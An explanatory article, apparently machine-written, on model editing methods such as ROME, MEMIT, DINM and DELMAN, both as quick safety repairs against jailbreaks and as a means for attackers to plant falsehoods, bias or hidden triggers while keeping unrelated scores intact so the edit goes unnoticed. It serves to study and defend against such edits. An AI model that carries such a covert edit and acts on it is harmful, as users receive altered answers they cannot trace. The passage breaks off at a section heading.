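# Model editing as a safety repair, and defences against malicious model edits

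## How model editing works and how it can repair or damage a model

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes one thing that a trained language model has learned and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Retraining is expensive, and facts go out of date between training runs. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with Olaf Scholz. A developer can change the answer to Friedrich Merz by altering a small part of the weights, without retraining.

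Model editing can also change how a model responds to harmful requests, so both defenders and attackers use it. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its use by "blue teams", a security term for the people who defend a system. One method in the survey, DINM, edits the weights behind toxic answers to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a safety-trained model answer requests it should refuse. An edit like this, made by the model's own defenders, is a safety repair. The survey also covers work in which attackers used the same tools to plant falsehoods, bias and hidden triggers. In April 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that no research had yet produced a defence designed specifically for such malicious edits.

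A defender might try to prevent a malicious edit, detect it from the model's answers, find it in the weights, or undo it. How well any of these can work depends on what the edit does to the weights.

### Facts as keys and values

Most editing research treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, written (s, r, o). "Michael Jordan plays basketball" becomes (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). To retrieve the fact, researchers prompt the model with s and r, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and check what it predicts next. An edit replaces the object with a new one, such as baseball.

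Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that the triple format leaves out spatial, mathematical and procedural knowledge, and that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. A habit of refusing dangerous requests doesn't obviously fit into a triple either, so using the basic method for safety repair goes beyond what it was designed to do.

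The next step is to locate the object in the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. The MLP contains two matrices, and the second, called W here, is the one that matters for editing.

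*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats a weight matrix W as a store of key-value pairs. When the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, W receives a vector k, the key, which encodes the subject. Multiplying W by k gives the value, v = Wk, which encodes what the model has memorised about that subject. W holds all the pairs on top of one another, with no separate slot for a subject such as Michael Jordan, so changing one pair can disturb others.

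Their evidence for this came from causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements under three conditions. The first run was unaltered. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the first run. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss. At that token, MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. The middle-layer MLPs therefore seem to be important for recalling a fact about a named subject, though these averages don't show that a fact is stored in a single layer.

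### The ROME update, worked by hand

Meng and colleagues then tested the idea by writing a new fact into W directly. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), is the standard example of a locate-and-edit method, one that finds the weights tied to a fact and rewrites them. It replaces W with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The symbols are as follows.

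- W is the matrix before the edit and W′ the matrix after it.
- k\* is the key of the subject. ROME takes an average over several short texts that end in the subject's name, because the key shifts a little with whatever comes before.
- v\* is the value that the subject should have from now on. ROME finds it by adjusting a vector until the model, with that vector in place of the MLP's normal output, predicts the new object. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "[subject] is a" close to what they were.
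- v\* − Wk\* is the residual, the gap between the wanted value and the present one.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in the store. Nobody has a list of those keys, so the method estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- The raised T turns a column into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

The top of the fraction is a column times a row, which gives a matrix. The bottom is a number that scales the change so that W′k\* equals v\*. Among all the matrices that satisfy this condition, W′ disturbs the stored pairs least, measured by squared error.

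A case with two dimensions is small enough to do by hand. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that every key at first returns itself, and let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (1, 1). The residual is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The change is therefore the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0), and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

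The edited key (1, 0) now returns (1, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), since it has nothing in common with k\*. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return itself, now returns (0.6, 1.4). Nobody asked for that. It points partly in the direction of k\*, so it picks up 0.6 of the residual. For any key k the general rule is

$$W'k = Wk + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

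and the fraction on the right measures how much of the edit spills over.

C determines which keys the edit leaves unchanged. Suppose the store held two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then C is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and the same edit gives W′ = [[1, 0], [1, 0]]. The second stored key, (1, 1), still returns exactly (1, 1), even though it overlaps heavily with k\*. The key (0, 1) now returns (0, 0), because it was not stored and so the formula did not protect it. With only two keys in two dimensions, the protection can be perfect. A real layer holds far more associations, and C is only an estimate, so some spill onto other keys is normal.

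### Measuring an edit

Researchers score an edit on three things. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is whether the edit also takes effect on rephrased or related inputs, such as "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" Locality, which many papers call specificity, is whether unrelated answers stay the same. For example, the model should still answer "basketball" when asked about Kobe Bryant or Magic Johnson.

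How much damage an edit appears to do depends on which facts are tested. Meng and colleagues found that locality scores on an older test, zsRE, barely differed between editing methods, because zsRE uses randomly chosen facts, while unintended changes mostly affect neighbouring subjects. They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, each with rephrasings and prompts about neighbouring subjects. Efficacy on CounterFact is the share of cases in which the model gives the false object a higher probability than the true one, which the unedited model already does about a fifth of the time. Locality is the share of neighbouring prompts for which the true object still has the higher probability.

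| CounterFact scores (%) | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, one fact by fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, one fact by ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts by ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts by MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training on the new fact, teaches the model that fact but corrupts related ones. After the editing method ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model then called him the inventor of the first vaccine, but the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan did not change. After the same edit with two rival methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

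The three scores don't cover everything. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. A later paper by Meng and colleagues reports that GPT-J, after being fine-tuned on 10,000 facts, had an efficacy of 99.4% but could no longer write usable text.

A malicious editor tries to score well on the same three measures. In the threat model of *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), the attacker has neither the original training data nor the means to retrain the model fully, but chooses what to insert and tries to keep the model's unrelated abilities intact so that nobody notices. The good locality that makes a repair safe to release therefore also makes a malicious edit hard to detect. Both of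 the 2022 papers that introduced these methods warned that someone could use them to put false or damaging information into a model.

### Many edits at once: MEMIT

ROME writes one fact at a time, and the table shows the results of applying it 10,000 times in a row. Meng and colleagues built MEMIT for large batches of edits, and it differs from ROME in two ways.

The first is the condition on the new facts. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts it, ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT fits old and new facts together by least squares. The change to a matrix is

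$$\Delta = RK_1^{\mathsf T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of R are their residuals, and C₀ plays the part of C, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old associations get. With the numbers of the worked example, and C₀ equal to the identity, Δ is [[0, 0], [0.5, 0]]. The edited key then returns (1, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. The spill onto (0.6, 0.8) is also half of what it was.

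The second difference, which makes up for these partial changes, is that MEMIT spreads the edit over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), so no single matrix has to change very much. It first calculates what the vector at the last of these layers would have to be for the model to give all the new answers. Then it updates the layers in order, starting with the lowest. Layer 3 takes on a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, layer 4 takes on a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 takes on the rest. MEMIT measures the keys again at each step because every change alters the inputs to the layers above.

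For small numbers of edits, ROME still generalises slightly better than MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's strict equality constraint. MEMIT has side effects too: locality on GPT-J fell from 83.5% to 73.7% after the 10,000 edits. When edits are made one after another rather than in a batch, the spillover shown in the worked example builds up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that scores for neighbouring facts on GPT-J declined continuously as single edits accumulated, with both ROME and MEMIT.

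### Other ways to edit

Locate-and-edit methods are one of several families of model editing methods. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give an overview of the others in *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing.

Some methods, such as MEND and MALMEN, train a second network to do the editing. This network learns to predict which weight changes will produce the desired output. MEND predicts them from the gradient, the signal that ordinary training would use to adjust the model to the new fact. The second network takes effort to train, but it then makes edits quickly. MEND edits ten facts in LLaMA-7B in less than 7 seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170.

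Other methods, such as SERAC, GRACE and WISE, leave the original weights unchanged and store the new facts in an external memory. The model uses this memory when a question seems related to one of those facts.

An in-context edit leaves the model unchanged. It adds the new fact to the input as text, and the model follows it. The best-known method, IKE, uses about 33 worked examples to change a single fact. The categories are not sharply defined: Youssef and colleagues class IKE as a memory method, while the 2026 benchmark lists WISE as an in-context one. For a defender, the useful distinction is whether an edit changes the weights, and by how much. According to the same overview, ROME changes at most 1% of a model's weights, MEMIT at most 3.4%, MEND 4% and MALMEN 7%.

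### The shape of the trace

Rank and singular value decomposition (SVD), two ideas from linear algebra, describe the trace that ROME and MEMIT leave in a model's weights. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same row, and such a matrix has rank one. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. ROME's change is a column times a row, so it has rank one however large W is. Training on thousands of examples would not be expected to produce such a simple change.

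SVD writes any matrix M as a sum of rank-one parts,

$$M = \sigma_1u_1v_1^{\mathsf T} + \sigma_2u_2v_2^{\mathsf T} + \dots$$

where the u's and v's are vectors of length one and the numbers σ, the singular values, give the size of each part from the largest down. In the worked example, the original matrix has singular values 1 and 1. The edited matrix has about 1.62 and 0.62, so the edit has made one direction stand out. Youssef and colleagues try to reverse edits by dropping the largest parts of an edited matrix, on the assumption that the edit sits there.

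The edit is much easier to detect from the difference W′ − W than from W′ alone. The difference has one singular value of 1 and another of exactly 0, which shows that a single fact was inserted. W′ is a full-rank matrix with slightly uneven singular values, and the singular values of real matrices are uneven even before editing.

### Who can see what

Claims about defences are therefore hard to compare unless one knows what the defender has in hand.

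A defender is best placed when they hold both the original and the edited weights, because they can subtract one from the other. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show that for MEMIT the rank of this difference generally equals the number of edited facts. They could also identify which subjects had been edited, with a recall of over 99% on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They present this as an attack, since a company that edits private data out of a model thereby reveals what it removed, but a defender can use the same method to look for a malicious edit. The method assumes that the investigator knows how the model was edited and has a pool of candidate subjects that includes the right ones. A defender with the original weights, usually the company that made the model, can also simply restore them. Finding an edit is harder when a third party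 has fine-tuned the model for an honest purpose and also slipped in the edit, because the difference then contains both changes.

Someone who downloads a model of uncertain origin often has only the edited weights. Youssef and colleagues work under this restriction. They have neither the original matrix nor the prompt used for the edit, so they must rely on the structure of the edited matrix and the weights around it.

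A defender with any kind of access to the model may also have a list of suspect facts. Earlier detection methods took such a list and used the model's internal vectors or output probabilities to judge whether each fact had been edited. Youssef and colleagues call the assumption that defenders have this list "highly impractical". That seems right for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything an attacker might change. A hospital that worries mainly about drug doses could perhaps make a list more easily.

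Most people see only a model's outputs, and general tests won't help them much to detect a malicious edit. In the experiments in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), edits that planted misinformation or bias barely changed the model's general knowledge and reasoning scores. A user might still come across the altered answer, but would have little reason to attribute it to an edit, because unedited models often get things wrong too.

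In-context edits do not follow this ordering because they leave the weights unchanged. A company that has the original model therefore learns nothing by subtracting its weights from those of the edited model. The evidence is in the text the model received and the output it produced.

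## The case for editing as a quick safety repair

When users discover a new way to get harmful answers out of a released language model, the company usually does another round of safety training, which needs many examples and takes time to prepare, run and check. As a quicker fix, defenders who favour editing propose taking one exchange in which the model failed, changing a small part of the weights so that the model refuses, and leaving the full retraining for later.

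In their April 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues argue for using model editing as a quick safety repair. As models grow, they write, the gaps between rounds of safety training get longer, and new risks appear in those gaps, for instance when a political situation changes. Editing can address these risks in time because it is orders of magnitude faster than safety training. They want editing to be used alongside regular safety training, which would still set the general rules. However, they consider changing the original weights risky and think plug-in modules outside the model may become the more common solution.

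The survey contains little evidence for this view. Besides DINM, it cites three blue-team papers in a single sentence that gives no results. A table lists one of the three as PEM and marks it as a defence that changes the weights. PEM probably stands for "parameter-efficient module", the technique behind Ext-Sub, which did much worse than DINM in the tests below. The case for quick repairs therefore depends on the papers that tried them, starting with DINM.

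### DINM: one example and one matrix

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) is named after the monitoring of a patient's nerves during surgery. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* because the standard fact editors don't transfer to harmful requests. ROME and MEMIT need a subject, such as Michael Jordan, whose key they can look up. A jailbreak may be an invented story several sentences long, and the answer is harmful because of its overall meaning.

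DINM starts from a single example with three parts: a harmful question inside a jailbreak, an unsafe answer to it, and a safe answer. It first runs both answers through the model and compares the vectors that they produce at each layer. It picks the layer ℓ where the two are furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2$$

Within that layer it trains only the second matrix of the MLP, the same kind of matrix W that ROME edits. Every other weight in the model stays fixed. Ten steps of ordinary gradient training then reduce the following loss:

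$$\mathcal{L} = c\,\bigl[-\log P_{W'}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X, S)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{W'}(\cdot \mid q, S)\,\big\|\,P_{W}(\cdot \mid q, S)\bigr)$$

The symbols are as follows.

- X is the harmful query and Y_safe the safe answer. The first term gets smaller as the edited model finds the safe answer more likely. A safe answer with a probability of 0.01 gives a value of 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7.
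- q is an ordinary request. In one of the examples, it asks for the pros and cons of dulling one's hearing with loud music.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the edited model treats q exactly as the original did, so this term protects ordinary answers.
- c sets the balance between the two terms. It was 0.1 in the experiments.
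- S is a sentence that DINM appends to every query, during the edit and afterwards. It asks the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

DINM is closer to a very short and narrow round of fine-tuning than to ROME's formula. Its change to the matrix need not have rank one, because it adds up contributions from many tokens over ten steps. A DINM repair would therefore not leave the simple trace that ROME leaves in the weights.

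DINM nearly always picks a late layer. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, it picked layer 29 for 1,147 of 1,350 examples and layer 30 or 32 for the rest. On Mistral-7B-v0.1 it picked the last layer every time. Wang and colleagues call the chosen matrix the "toxic region" and take the pattern as a sign that different kinds of harmful request activate the same part of the model. That may be right, but vectors in a transformer tend to get longer from layer to layer, so selecting by plain distance would favour late layers even if nothing harmful were concentrated there.

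### The tests on SafeEdit

To test the method, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit. It covers nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal acts, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. They used GPT-4 to write 60 harmful questions for each category, 540 in all. The researchers gathered 48 attack prompts from websites and recent papers and wrote some by hand. Of these, 38 wrap the question in a pretence, such as a role play. The test set combines ten questions from each category with each of 15 attack prompts, which gives 1,350 cases.

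For each case they edited the original model once and tested the result immediately, so edits never piled up. They tried the edited model on the case itself and on four variants:

- the same question without any attack prompt
- the same question inside a different attack prompt
- a different question inside the same attack prompt
- a different question inside a different attack prompt

A smaller language model classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers had trained it on answers that people had labelled, and it was about 97% accurate.

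Averaged over the four variants, the share of safe answers roughly doubled on both models. LLaMA2-7B-Chat started at 43.5% and reached 86.7% after the edit, while Mistral-7B rose from 47.3% to 96.8%. The last variant is the hardest, because both the question and the attack differ from those used for the edit. On that variant, the share rose from 21.15% to 77.54% on LLaMA2 and from 48.70% to 93.59% on Mistral. The other editing methods in the comparison did worse. MEND averaged 62.47% on LLaMA2 and 66.12% on Mistral. Ext-Sub, which trains a helpful and a toxic version of the model to work out which weights to subtract, averaged 58.92% and 53.12%.

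The edits also lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks. Mistral's score on a question-answering test fell from 51.24 to 47.53, and its score for summaries fell from 16.43 to 13.01. On LLaMA2, both scores fell by about two points. Some of the loss came from needless refusals. When the researchers asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologised and said that they had no opinions. Edited models also tended to repeat themselves. In one sample, the edited Mistral refused to help sell stolen art and then gave the same warning about the law over and over, an answer that the safety judge counts as a success.

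The question-answering and summary scores come from a single edit. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with three different examples, Mistral's question-answering scores were 44.56, 47.53 and 36.56. The reported loss of under four points was the smallest of the three. Someone with only one failure to work from can't choose an example that lowers the score less, although they could test the repaired model before releasing it.

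The results are also a few years old. Both models date from 2023, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model that its developer had not trained to refuse anything, which left a lot of room for improvement. The attack prompts were fixed, so nobody tried to find a new jailbreak against the repaired model.

### How much of the gain came from the added sentence

DINM has two parts, the change to the weights and the sentence S. The headline comparison tests both together against the original model, which evidently did not get the sentence. Wang and colleagues also report a run with the sentence but no edit, and it scores much higher than the original model. They also report a run with the edit but no sentence, so readers can separate the effects of the two parts.

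| Safe answers (%) | LLaMA2, four variants | LLaMA2, hardest variant | Mistral, four variants | Mistral, hardest variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5 | 21.2 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| Sentence only | 65.3 | 55.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Edit only | 77.7 | 52.2 | 75.7 | 60.6 |
| Edit and sentence | 86.7 | 77.5 | 96.8 | 93.6 |

The sentence alone achieves about half of the total gain on both models. On the hardest variant, it does better than the edit alone, clearly so on Mistral. This matters a lot for an urgent repair, because a company can add a sentence to every query without changing the weights and withdraw it at any time. With the sentence already in place, the edit still raises the average by another 21 points on LLaMA2 and 23 on Mistral.

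The sentence added to the prompt also seems to cause most of the damage to Mistral's performance on ordinary tasks. With only the sentence, the question-answering score was 40.82, lower than with the sentence and the edit together. With only the edit, it was 50.63, almost the same as for the original model, and the summary score went up slightly, so this particular edit was fairly precise. A blunter sentence, which told the model to refuse unsafe requests, made both models safer still but harmed their general performance more.

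Two other runs tested which parts of the edit matter. One left out the KL term, and the safety scores rose by only about one point. Mistral lost 1.5 points on question answering and LLaMA2 gained 1.4, so a single ordinary request doesn't protect much. The other run changed which layer of Mistral was edited. Averaged over five tests (the original case and its four variants), editing layer 32 gave 96.6% safe answers, layer 31 gave 77.6% and layer 1 gave 67.9%. The sentence without any edit gave 71.6%, so editing the wrong layer can be worse than not editing at all.

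### The comparison with ordinary safety training

Wang and colleagues tested the claim that one example can replace a training run by comparing editing with two common kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. Both used SafeEdit's training set of 4,050 examples, and the researchers tested all methods on questions that none of them had trained on.

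| | Safe answers, LLaMA2 (%) | Question answering, LLaMA2 | Safe answers, Mistral (%) | Question answering, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 55.2 | 48.0 | 51.2 |
| SFT | 81.3 | 54.6 | 87.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 84.2 | 50.1 | 93.7 | 6.1 |
| DINM, mean of three edits | 88.2 | 51.6 | 97.1 | 42.9 |

The paper's main results table lists DINM at 92.20% safe answers on LLaMA2, but the three edits listed separately average 88.23%, the figure used above. They range from 84.3% to 92.8%, so the weakest only matches DPO.

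Still, it is striking that one example did at least as well as 4,050. But the SFT and DPO runs were poor versions of safety training. A method that cuts a model's question-answering score from 51 to 6 has broken the model, and no company would release it. Mistral probably learned to refuse in general because the training set contained harmful queries and refusals but no ordinary questions, whereas DINM's loss function included an ordinary request. Developers normally mix ordinary questions into safety training to prevent this, and a fairer test would have done the same.

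Wang and colleagues also have a theory about why DINM generalises better. They trained a simple classifier on toxic internet comments and measured how closely the weights in the toxic region resembled what the classifier had learned. DINM reduced the resemblance by 2.72%. SFT and DPO barely changed it, but they shifted the signals that flow into the region. The researchers conclude that SFT and DPO bypass the harmful weights without removing them, so a new jailbreak might reach them again, while DINM partly erases them.

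They call this mechanism hypothetical, and the evidence for it is weak. DINM changes only the matrix that receives these signals, so the signals for a given input would stay the same whatever DINM did to the model's toxicity. The only remaining evidence is the 2.72% change in toxicity, which is small compared with the rise of almost 50 points in safe answers. The idea that editing removes a harmful ability while training only hides it remains a conjecture.

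### DELMAN: linking a harmful word to a refusal

A year later, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) found a way to use a fact editor after all, in *DELMAN*. They treat the harmful word in the request as the subject of the edit. If someone asks how to build a bomb, the edit ties the key for "bomb" to a value that leads to a refusal, just as ROME ties "Michael Jordan" to baseball.

The method begins with a list of harmful requests. GPT-4 picks out the word or phrase that makes each one harmful and writes five harmless passages that contain it. DELMAN runs these through the model and averages the keys for the word, which gives k\*. It then searches for the value

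$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \Bigl[-\log P_v(Y \mid r) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_v(\cdot \mid u)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid u)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where r is the harmful request and P_v stands for the model with v in place of the MLP's normal output. Y is a refusal, and DELMAN uses the same short apology for every request. The second term plays the same part as in DINM. Here u is a neutral question about the harmful word, such as "What is a bomb?", which the model should go on answering as before. The number λ sets the weight of this term. MEMIT's formula then writes all the pairs into the model at once, at layers 7 and 8.

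Wang and colleagues edited two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and the less strictly trained Vicuna-7B, using 200 plain requests from the HarmBench benchmark, without jailbreaks. They then attacked the models with three automatic jailbreak methods. GCG and AutoDAN search for text that makes the model comply, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. The following table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on Vicuna, averaged over three sets of requests that the edit had not used, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation on which higher is better.

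| Vicuna-7B | GCG (%) | AutoDAN (%) | PAIR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.7 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 6.77 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 19.3 | 27.7 | 16.3 | 5.64 |
| SafeDecoding | 2.7 | 15.3 | 11.3 | 6.61 |
| LED | 15.0 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 3.70 |
| DELMAN | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.84 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and SafeDecoding changes how the model picks its next word. LED, another editing method, fine-tunes a few chosen layers. No other method in the table combines attack success rates as low as DELMAN's with an undamaged conversation score, though DELMAN is not the best against every attack. On Llama-2 the attacks hardly ever succeeded after the edit, but the MT-Bench score dropped from 6.89 to 6.31, a larger loss than the LoRA or Vicuna results would suggest. Wang and colleagues criticise DINM as imprecise but did not include it in the comparison.

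An edit to one set of words can also protect against requests that don't contain them. Wang and colleagues found that an edit made only with requests about chemical and biological weapons also reduced successful attacks on other topics, such as misinformation. The likely reason is the spillover described in the previous section, which reaches any key that partly overlaps with the edited one. When they plotted the keys of harmful words from different categories, the keys overlapped heavily. Spillover is an error when the edit is meant to change a fact about Michael Jordan, but it is useful in a safety repair because nobody can list every harmful request in advance.

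Editing is also hard to target. When the researchers applied DELMAN to an arbitrary word in each request (the third from the end) instead of the harmful one, the attacks failed almost as often, with GCG succeeding in 1 to 3% of cases, but the MT-Bench score fell to 5.09. Linking almost any word to a refusal seems to make the model refuse more. If so, the main reason to choose harmful words is to keep refusals out of ordinary conversation.

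Wang and colleagues write that they generated attack prompts for each model under test, but they do not say whether this included the repaired versions. GCG adapts its text to a particular set of weights. If the prompts were generated on the original models, the results show that old jailbreaks stopped working, but an attacker who generated new prompts on the repaired model might do better.

A company that used editing as a routine repair would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Wang and colleagues made four successive edits to Llama-2, each for a different type of harmful request, and the earlier repairs kept working. After all four, GCG succeeded in at most 10% of cases on any of the four test sets, and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher than after the single large edit. But the damage from fact edits builds up over hundreds of edits, so four is a small number, and the researchers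 ask for longer tests.

### Repairing insecure code

Refusing is a simple behaviour, since the same apology fits every harmful request. Fixing a fault is a harder test of editing when the model has to learn a better answer. For example, models that write code sometimes reproduce security holes from their training data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to edit out this behaviour in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*.

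Sun and colleagues used 710 pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions, covering nine types of security hole. Each edit teaches the model to continue the code before the hole with the corrected lines. They applied all 710 edits, one after another, to each of six models. They compared three editing methods with CoSec, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a second, usually smaller model to steer it towards safer code as it writes. The editing methods were DINM, described above; UltraEdit, which calculates its change to the weights directly, without repeated training steps; and DEFER\*, which stores the corrections in an added module.

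An automatic code checker, CodeQL, then scanned the models' code for security holes. The table shows averages over the six models and three randomness settings. "Known" holes are of the nine types in the edits, and "new" holes are of 17 other types. The last column is the share of general programming tasks that the models solved on the first attempt.

| | Secure code, known holes (%) | Secure code, new holes (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
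|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 70.6 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
| DINM | 78.1 | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| UltraEdit | 75.0 | 58.5 | 39.3 |
| DEFER\* | 70.2 | 53.2 | 37.0 |
| CoSec | 71.2 | 57.5 | 37.5 |

Editing also makes generated code more secure, but the gains are much smaller than those for jailbreaks. Sun and colleagues report improvements of 15 to 25% in their summary, but in their detailed results DINM improved security by an average of 11% and UltraEdit by 6.5%, relative to the original models. On one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, DINM made the code less secure. For new types of vulnerability, the two better editors gained about 3.5 points, only one point more than CoSec.

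The drop in working code is harder to accept, because safer code is of little use to a programmer if it doesn't work. DINM improved security the most, but it reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B solved at the lowest randomness setting from 38.1% to 24.0%. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 26.7% to 12.8%. UltraEdit balanced security and working code better overall, but it seriously harmed two of the six models.

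The number of examples matters here too. With 50 pairs instead of 710, DINM did far less damage to Llama-3.2-3B, which still solved 23.1% of the tasks. But at the same setting its code was secure in only 63.1% of cases, compared with 61.3% for the original model and 70.6% after all 710 edits. At the other two settings it was slightly less secure than the original. Although a few examples were enough to teach a model to refuse, they were not enough to teach it to write safe code.

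The defenders' claim that editing is fast is well supported. UltraEdit took between 57 and 103 seconds to make all 710 edits on a single graphics processor, and DINM took less than four minutes. Training CoSec's second model took from ten minutes to well over an hour and a half. An edited model also runs at nearly its normal speed in most cases. CoSec slowed every model, often to less than half its normal speed, because two models have to process each word.

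Sun and colleagues then tried to undo the damage. After UltraEdit they trained the model further on ordinary programming tasks, with a penalty for moving the edited weights away from their new values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} + \mu\,\lVert \theta_{\text{edit}} - \theta_{\text{edit}}^{e} \rVert^2$$

The first term is the normal training loss on code. In the second, θ_edit is the set of weights that UltraEdit changed, θᵉ_edit is their values just after the edit, and μ is the strength of the penalty. They call this method SafeEdit, which is unrelated to the 2024 benchmark. The method raised the share of tasks solved by 12 to 16 percentage points over UltraEdit alone, and the code stayed about as secure on average.

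After the extra training, most of the models solved more tasks than they had before the edit, so the training improved their programming as well as repairing the damage. It might have improved the original models too. On Llama-3.1-8B, the training took 25,719 seconds, or about seven hours, compared with 95 seconds for the edit. A company could release the edited model first and the retrained model later, but users would have to use the damaged version in between.

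These six models came out in 2024 or earlier and have at most 8 billion weights. Neither this work nor the papers on DINM and DELMAN includes a model from 2025 or 2026, or one close to the size of those the leading companies offer to the public. It is not known whether a quick edit would work as well on a current model, which has had far more safety training before any edit.

### Private data and bias

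Wang and colleagues' tests of DINM give a first idea of how well editing handles privacy and bias. They edited LLaMA2-7B-Chat and retried harmful inputs that the original model had answered unsafely. After an edit based on a privacy example, the model answered 98.0% of the privacy inputs safely, and after one based on a bias example, it answered 97.8% of the bias inputs safely. With either edit, it also answered about three quarters of the inputs in the other categories safely.

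In both cases the model learned to refuse requests, such as for someone's address or a prejudiced remark. But a model that refuses to insult a group of people can still rate their job applications lower, and no refusal test would reveal this. Similarly, a model that refuses to give out an address may still have it stored in its weights.

Other researchers have targeted the stored data itself. DEPN, a 2023 method, looks for the neurons (single units inside the MLP) that hold private information and edits them. Wang and colleagues list it among the attempts to make models safer by editing. In the 2025 survey, however, Wang and colleagues list it as an attack that edits such neurons so that the model reveals the private information. Knowing where a model stores private information helps with both removing and revealing it, and even an edit intended to delete the information can expose the people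 it was meant to protect.

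## The case that editing hides faults and creates new ones

Researchers usually test an edited model with questions close to the one used for the edit. A model can pass such a test even if the edit did not work as intended, and sceptics think this happens often. They argue that many edits work through shortcuts and that repeated edits damage unrelated abilities. They also argue that the old answer often stays in the model, and that asking the question another way can bring it out.

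Nearly all of their evidence comes from edits to facts, such as a person's mother tongue. It applies to safety repairs only to the extent that they work the same way as factual edits. DELMAN uses MEMIT's formula, so it is close to a factual edit. DINM trains one matrix for ten steps, so it is more like a short round of fine-tuning.

### Edited models and the word "not"

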